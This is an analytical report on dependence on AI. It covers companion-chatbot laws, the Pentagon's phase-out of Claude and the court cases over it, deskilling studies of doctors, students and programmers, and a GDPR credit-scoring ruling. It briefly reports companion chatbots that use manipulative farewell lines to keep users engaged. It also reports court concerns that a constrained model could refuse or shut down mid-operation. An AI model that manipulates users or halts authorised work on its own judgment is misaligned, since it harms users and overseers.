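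Asking people again a week later would probably catch more of the messages they regret. It wouldn't help much with false beliefs they still hold, which someone else would have to check. Anthropic proposes safeguards that look for patterns across a user's conversations, since its current ones mostly examine single exchanges. That would require the company to monitor its most vulnerable users more closely.

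### New rules on companion design

Governments have started to regulate companion design without waiting for users to complain. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, include duties on emotional dependency and addiction. A draft of the rules, described by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), required a service to end promptly when a user asked to leave by button or keyword, barred providers from obstructing the user, and required a prompt to take a break after two hours. A summary of the final rules by the newswire GMT8 Press lists convenient ways to exit and options to copy or delete conversation data.

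California's governor signed a law on children's use of companion chatbots on 10 September 2026, and its main requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires companies that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child can chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot doesn't carry memories between conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The state's previous law, *CA SB243* (California Legislature), dealt with long sessions by requiring a reminder every three hours.

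New York followed on 28 October with a stricter law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans emotional appeals, flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot has human feelings or a personal relationship with the user. The ban applies unless the company has established that the user is an adult. Each violation can cost the company up to $25,000. The law covers general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service.

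A companion app that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" would clearly break New York's law. The reply that kept people longest, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing," might not, because it contains no flattery or expression of feeling. California's rule against discouraging breaks seems to cover that reply better, though a company could argue that one more sentence doesn't discourage anyone from taking a break.

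New York's law may also prohibit some helpful replies. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The law restricts the use of health information from earlier sessions, so the chatbot might not be allowed to warn the child. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says companies may have to restrict tutoring and homework tools.

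All the participants in the farewell experiments were adults, and neither state's law protects adults whose age the company has checked. Those adults must rely on general consumer protection law. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

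## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Large institutions can also come to depend on one AI provider, though usually more because of approvals, software and staff habits than affection. In February 2026 the US government ordered the Department of Defense to stop using Anthropic's Claude, and the department took about seven months to do so.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Claude was the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks, according to a Reuters article that Air Force Times ran in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that until recently it had been the only one.

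Palantir, a defence software company, hosted Claude on these networks and used it in its Maven Smart System, which provides intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude ran on top of existing software and could not fire a weapon.

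### The dispute over two uses

Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

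In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use technology for any lawful purpose. It would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (2026).

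The Pentagon could not easily stop using Claude at that point. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later recalled a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders saw that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

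On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. Or he might keep Claude in military use by invoking the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

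Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and agencies like it six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the formal designation in March was narrower, covering procurement for national security systems.

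The Pentagon's threat to leave was credible and expensive for Anthropic, which feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The threat still failed because Anthropic evidently valued the two limits more than the Pentagon's business, as the game by Clark and the Golders would predict. Anthropic may also have gained customers elsewhere. It said more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the order.

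### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, each of which lets the government exclude risky suppliers from sensitive systems. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Its lawyers later put more weight on the risk that Anthropic could build its own moral and policy judgments into a future version of Claude without telling the military.

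In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled them illegal on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once it was running on military systems, and that the military tested each new version before using it. Lin also noted that the government had kept negotiating with a company it called a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

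On 8 April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a national security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation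 that Lin had accepted.

The two rulings concern separate designations, so the second did not overturn the first. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

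Everyone in the two lawsuits accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and choose another supplier. Lin's orders did not prevent this, so the removal went ahead while the lawsuits continued. The courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon could also brand Anthropic a security risk, which affects what Anthropic can sell to other military contractors.

### What made Claude hard to replace

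Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, suspended it on a shared AI platform the same day. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Government lawyers later said these agencies were choosing among optional AI models, which may explain why they moved so quickly.

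Replacing the model itself was also simple at the Pentagon, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American. But the new model needed security approval before it could handle classified data. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office took months.

Palantir's Maven system also used several prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the system. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, developers faced losing agents they had built to search huge amounts of data. Their problem was the same as the hotel-booking team's, but harder because much of the work was on classified networks.

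Staff also had to learn the new model's weaknesses. People who have used Claude for months know which requests it handles badly and which answers they need to check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Scientific American expected the change to affect the most skilled users most, because they had built the most customised workflows. This relearning is easy to overlook because it happens after the new system is running, when officials may already have reported the move as finished.

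Until replacements were ready, some work went back to older methods. One official told Reuters that staff were using tools such as Microsoft Excel for some tasks Claude had done, including searching large datasets. The Pentagon therefore still had a conventional fallback for those tasks. Reuters didn't report how many tasks were affected or how much longer they took. A method that works for a few weeks on some tasks might not be enough if every AI system failed.

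Some staff deliberately delayed the change because they were still building workflows with Claude or expected the dispute to end before the deadline. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly for that reason. If a workflow costs $100,000 to rebuild and there is an even chance that Claude will be allowed back, waiting saves $50,000 on average, as long as there is time to finish later. Michael's message of 4 March suggests that a settlement was plausible.

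Delay was also one of the few ways users could resist. Their leaders had decided to remove Claude, but staff had to do most of the work. An IT contractor said career technology staff hated the decision because they had finally got people comfortable with AI and thought Claude was the best model available. The official who described the return to Excel said staff were obeying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

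Contractors faced similar costs, including some that used Claude as just one component of their products. Trade associations told the court in California that their members might have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any part of its work.

### How long it took

In March, one contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems built on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the security company RunSafe, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. The Pentagon allowed 180 days, which ended in early September.

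Some parts of the military acted quickly. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said the service would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. But in June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems.

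On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent had moved, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. It says the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target by about two months because so many systems contained Claude, though the dates suggest a delay nearer to five weeks. Later in October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

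| Date in 2026 | Source of the account | Estimate or progress |
|---|---|---|
| March | IT contractor | Recertification could take months |
| March | Joe Saunders, RunSafe | Certification could take 12 to 18 months |
| March | Pentagon order | Removal within 180 days |
| June | Tech Times | Testing of replacements still under way |
| 10 September | Emil Michael | About 90% moved, Maven months earlier |
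| 5 October | BBC, as 정 relayed it | Use over, after a missed target |
| By mid-October | Shyam Sankar, Palantir | Use over, operations not hampered |

The contractor's estimate of months was about right, and the move took roughly half as long as Saunders's lower figure. But Saunders was describing replacing a whole system, whereas Palantir kept Maven and changed the model inside it. The Pentagon also controls many of its own approvals and could speed them up. Rivals wanted the work too, and OpenAI announced within hours of Trump's order that it had an agreement to put its models on classified networks.

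These advantages make the Pentagon a poor guide to how long other institutions would need. A hospital that wanted to replace an AI system might have to wait for an outside regulator, and its software supplier might not rebuild anything for one customer. The Pentagon missed its deadline even with its advantages and a presidential order.

The accounts of how the move ended are also hard to check. Michael didn't say whether the 90 per cent measured systems, users, tasks or something else, and these counts could differ widely. The last 10 per cent may have contained the hardest cases. 정's article does not say which systems caused the delay, so Michael's statement that Maven moved early could be true even though other systems were late. Both Michael and Sankar had reasons to describe the move as a success, because Michael had led the break with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven.

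Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model around April. Those reports don't show whether the agency was still using it in October, when Sankar said the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models. If it was, the department had removed Claude from its older systems while one of its agencies kept using a newer Anthropic product.

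It is also unclear whether the replacements work as well as Claude. In March the IT contractor told Reuters that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. They could both be right, because the models had changed between March and September, but neither offered test results. One official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of features such as agents and access to email. Claude never became available on that platform, so the complaint is better evidence of the platform's limitations than of what was lost by replacing Claude.

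### Several suppliers instead of one

The Pentagon left one AI company for others, and its reliance on AI in general probably grew during those months. It had planned GenAI.mil for more than three million military members, civilian employees and contractors. One official told Vincent that staff had to put a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. If many managers set the same rule, fewer people will practise the work without AI, and a failure affecting every supplier would be harder to cope with than it would have been in March, when some staff could go back to Excel.

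Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. If that model had been Google's Gemini or another model that fell behind, he said, soldiers would have been left with an inferior tool. He proposed having several models because the leading one changes so often. On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which had started with Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the department would keep building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock".

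Having contracts with three companies helps only if the replacements are ready to use. Suppose approving a new model takes nine months and rebuilding the workflows takes another three. An office that starts after a dispute breaks out would need a year, while one that already has a second approved model would need three months and could meet a 180-day deadline. It could shorten that further by running some real work on the second model throughout the year, so that staff already know its weaknesses. This practice, called multi-homing, requires maintaining two versions of the same workflow even in years when nothing goes wrong.

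Several suppliers may also insist on similar terms. OpenAI said it had sought protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons in its own agreement. It soon had to amend that agreement, adding surveillance limits after a public and internal backlash, according to Scientific American. If most leading companies refuse a particular use, a customer that wants it cannot get it by changing provider.

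The Pentagon also still depends on Palantir, whose contracts related to Maven have a potential value of more than $1 billion. Because Maven can run different companies' models, the military could change the model without replacing the platform. Leaving Palantir could be harder, because the military would have to move the data, workflows and training that stayed in place this time.

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget had already warned federal agencies about lock-in. Its Memorandum M-25-22 tells agencies to protect themselves when they buy AI, for example with contract terms on moving data and models, transferring knowledge and making prices clear. But the memorandum excludes national security systems, so it did not apply to Claude's classified work, and the Pentagon had to secure such protections itself.

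During the phase-out, the Pentagon could keep using copies of Claude that were already running while it prepared replacements, because Anthropic could not switch them off. ChatGPT users did not have this protection when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. But the running copies would not improve, and the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's cooperation to get newer versions.

A contract can also set exit terms in advance. It could require the supplier to keep providing the service for a fixed period, help transfer the work and hand over the prompts and workflows its staff built for the customer. Before the break, Amodei had offered to help with a transition. Trump later demanded that help and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not cooperate.

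## Doctors, students and programmers when the AI is taken away

Some Pentagon staff could go back to Excel because they had used it before Claude arrived. A recruit who had only ever searched large datasets with Claude would have had no older method to use. The term "deskilling" covers both losing a skill and never acquiring it, but the two problems need different remedies. People may recover a lost skill with practice, while those who never had it must learn it from the start and may not realise that anything is missing. Taking the AI away and measuring people's work is the most direct way to find out what they can still do.

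### Colonoscopies in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial, using it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies,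 and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to overreliance on AI.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of six percentage points in a sample of this size. But the centres also became busier that winter. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each search took. The fall remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for things they hadn't recorded. The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been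 partly luck.

Without a comparison group of clinics that never got AI, nobody can tell how much of the six-point fall would have happened anyway. If such clinics had dropped from 28 to 25 per cent over the same winter, AI could account for only about half of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, similarly warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

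The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may mainly have missed the less dangerous ones. On days with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was better than on days without it but no better than before the software arrived. If using AI does make doctors worse without it, trials that compare AI with ordinary colonoscopy will overstate its benefit.

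### A longer trial in Norway

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial that withdrew the software completely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
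|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

*Share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, from Pedersen and colleagues.*

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. After the AI was taken away, neither group did clearly better or worse than at the start. A moderate loss is still possible, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish result.

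Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive on days without AI but had not lost the skill. The earlier switching example, in which the value of unaided work falls steadily each month, may therefore be too pessimistic for experts who take breaks from AI. Alternatively, the Norwegian trial may have missed a real decline because it did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres.

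Other research on doctors is mostly reassuring but weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection rates did not fall. But that study ran for three years, and doctors may have gained enough experience in that time to hide a loss of skill.

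It is harder to say whether beginners learn properly with AI. In Norway, an average of about 17 months passed between the less experienced doctors' first and last phases, so they would probably have improved anyway. Three of the seven also did no more than 25 examinations after losing AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but it studied only six doctors.

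### Maths practice in Turkey

Studies of school students are a better test of whether AI prevents people from acquiring a skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. It ran over four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost. In each session, students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without notes or AI.

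The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. One practised with only a textbook and course notes. Another also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but with instructions that drew on teachers' advice and were meant to protect learning.

During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. In the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had AI. That figure is relative, so a class that would have averaged 60 out of 100 would average about 50. The GPT Tutor students did about as well as those without AI.

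Students often asked GPT Base for the answer and copied it, but with GPT Tutor they were more likely to ask for help or try an answer themselves. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the GPT Base students did not think they had learned less, so they saw no reason to complain, like the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs.

AI can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn a new topic with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average student above about 60 per cent of those without it, and the gain was still there a week later. They did better partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information. These undergraduates seem to have used AI to make time for learning,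 whereas the Turkish students who copied answers had skipped practising what the exam tested.

### Six ways to learn a programming library

Experienced professionals also have to learn new skills at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

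Programmers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and those who hadn't averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI users weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the AI. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

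Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found that scores depended heavily on how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
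| Left all the coding to AI | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The programmers chose their own approach, so the more motivated ones may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. Each row covers so few people that the percentages are rough. Still, leaving all the coding to AI saved only two and a half minutes compared with asking it about concepts. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with coding agents, which require fewer questions from the user.

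### Giving up sooner

People can also keep a skill but become less willing to use it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments in which paid volunteers solved problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Control groups worked without AI throughout. There was no penalty for wrong answers, and anyone could skip a problem.

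| Experiment | People | Solved: AI removed | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: AI removed | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

*Results for the final three problems, from Liu and colleagues.*

The second version gives the better estimate for fractions because the researchers screened people before giving anyone AI. In the first, they excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could copy the answers and stay in the sample. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points in the first version to 6 in the second, where the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

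Part of the gap probably comes from practice, because the control group had just worked through 11 problems unaided. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels like more effort. Lost knowledge doesn't explain the gap, since adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. Those participants solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints, although the two groups had started out about equally able.

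The researchers tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for an hour or builds up over years of use. If it does build up, employers could overestimate how well their staff would cope during an outage, because an employee who can write a report unaided may still give up after ten minutes.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the ban to study what happened when people lost AI during their ordinary work. They tracked more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared Italians with users in other European countries, a comparison group that the Polish study lacked. Italian developers' output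 fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

Some of the Italian developers may have kept using ChatGPT or switched to another provider, so their recovery doesn't show that they could manage without AI. Use of tools for bypassing internet censorship rose, which suggests that many people got around the ban. GitHub's own AI assistant, Copilot, also remained available.

Later estimates of the loss in output were smaller. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall change in Italian users' output over a short period, and less experienced users produced more and better work without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025), which covered more than the first few days, estimated that productivity fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban. The studies measured output differently and over different periods, so the "about half" estimate describes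 a brief disruption, not ChatGPT's value to a programmer.

ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and these developers had learned their trade without it. The ban could show how quickly they adjusted, but they had hardly had time to lose any skills. A similar ban now would affect some programmers who have never held a job without AI.

Ordinary service outages would be a more natural test of skill, but most are too short to reveal much. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries to study how knowledge workers experienced going without language models. Diaries can record frustration and workarounds, but they are a poor measure of how much worse the work became.

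### School districts that refuse AI

Institutions can also refuse AI so that people learn to work without it. The two largest school districts in the United States did so in September 2026. New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*.

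Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* reported in November that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

The Turkish experiment supports keeping plain chatbots out of maths practice. GPT Tutor did no clear harm, so the experiment doesn't show that a school should ban tools like it, though it suggests that a ban would do little damage to exam results. Older students could lose more from a ban, since the undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's experiment learned more with AI. On this evidence, New York's decision to limit its ban to younger children is easier to defend than a moratorium for everyone.

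Bans are also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of those assigned to work without AI used it anyway. About 25 per cent still did in the next pilot, after a stricter warning, even though they were adults in a paid study. The researchers eventually changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. FutureEd described a June 2026 paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, in which apparent AI use among maths students disappeared under supervision. Schools can supervise classrooms but not homework, so a ban will probably achieve more if teachers also move important written work into lessons.

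### Skills that people can afford to lose

Many lost skills, such as fast long division, are not worth the time it would take to keep them. Shen and Tamkin note that accounting software freed accountants from raw calculation to look for better bookkeeping and tax strategies. They also expect that programmers will have less need to remember the exact wording of commands. If a less skilled doctor with AI found more adenomas than a highly skilled doctor without it, patients would be better off with the AI.

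This is a good argument where the tool more than makes up for the lost skill, but the Polish results don't show that the tool did. Liu and colleagues add that some skills are steps towards others. A calculator can handle fractions perfectly, but a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra.

People also need some skills to check the AI's work, even if it never breaks down. A developer who can't read code can't independently tell whether an agent has fixed a bug. Officials who review automated decisions have the same problem if they have become used to deferring to the machine. Debugging, where Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap, is therefore more worth protecting than the ability to write code from memory.

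### When to practise without AI

People need to be able to work without AI wherever an outage would cause serious harm before anyone could restore the service or switch providers. Ambulance dispatchers need this ability because they can't wait even ten minutes for the AI to come back, whereas a marketing department can usually wait a day. Only some staff have to keep the skill. An emergency call centre with 200 staff might need 40 who can assess calls without AI, provided enough of them are on every shift.

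Pilots have faced this problem for longer. Bastani and colleagues cite US Federal Aviation Administration advice that pilots minimise their use of autopilot so they can still fly safely when it fails.

In medicine, practising without AI may harm some patients. Going by the raw Norwegian figures, the less experienced doctors would find polyps in three to eight fewer patients per 100 colonoscopies done without AI. The experienced doctors' patients would be little affected, because AI made no clear difference to what those doctors found. Beginners could practise partly on recorded examinations, where a missed polyp harms nobody.

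It is less clear how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the software arrived. If AI caused the fall in detection, alternating between days with and without it did not prevent the harm. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether and showed no clear loss. Longer breaks may therefore work better than alternate days, but neither study compared the two.

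In an office, an occasional day without AI is more useful as a drill than as training. Suppose agents save each of the six developers on the hotel-booking team three hours a day. If the team went without them one day a month, it would lose 18 hours of work. One day a month is probably too little practice to keep anyone good at finding faults. But the team would find out who lacks a password for the test servers and which parts of the code nobody understands, while the agents are still available to explain them.

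## Refusing or correcting an automated decision: the SCHUFA credit score case

Unlike the hotel-booking team, which can choose to spend a day without its agents, borrowers, job applicants and benefit claimants cannot choose to go without the software that assesses them. They also lack a customer's leverage. A credit agency, for example, earns its money from lenders, so it loses no money when a borrower is unhappy, and going to another lender may not help if that lender buys the same score. Their remaining options are to refuse the automated decision or get it corrected.

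### A refused loan in Germany

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other clients how likely someone is to repay a debt. It calculates this probability, called a score, by comparing the person with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data and delete entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

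After the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a score could be such a decision, or whether only the lender's refusal counted.

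In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered whether calculating a credit score met the GDPR's conditions for an automated decision. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The score met the automation condition because software produced it. Whether it significantly affected OQ depended on how lenders used it, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself a decision.

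The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have decided anything, so it wouldn't have to give borrowers a detailed explanation. The bank couldn't give one either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

*To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) describes this as the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22. The reasoning probably applies beyond credit, since an employer who interviews only the applicants that a vendor's software ranks highest also draws strongly on the software. But the test is hard for an outsider to apply. A bank that refuses 98 per cent of people with low scores clearly draws strongly on the scores, while one that refuses 60 per cent after a loan officer has looked at income and savings may not, and a rejected applicant might get the same letter from either bank.

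### What the borrower gets

Article 22 is a prohibition, and the judges said it applies even if nobody invokes it. A company may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person put their side of the case, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. A national law that authorises automation must include the same safeguards.

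The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German law on scoring because the law regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies calculate them. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to resolve those doubts, as the CJEU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains.

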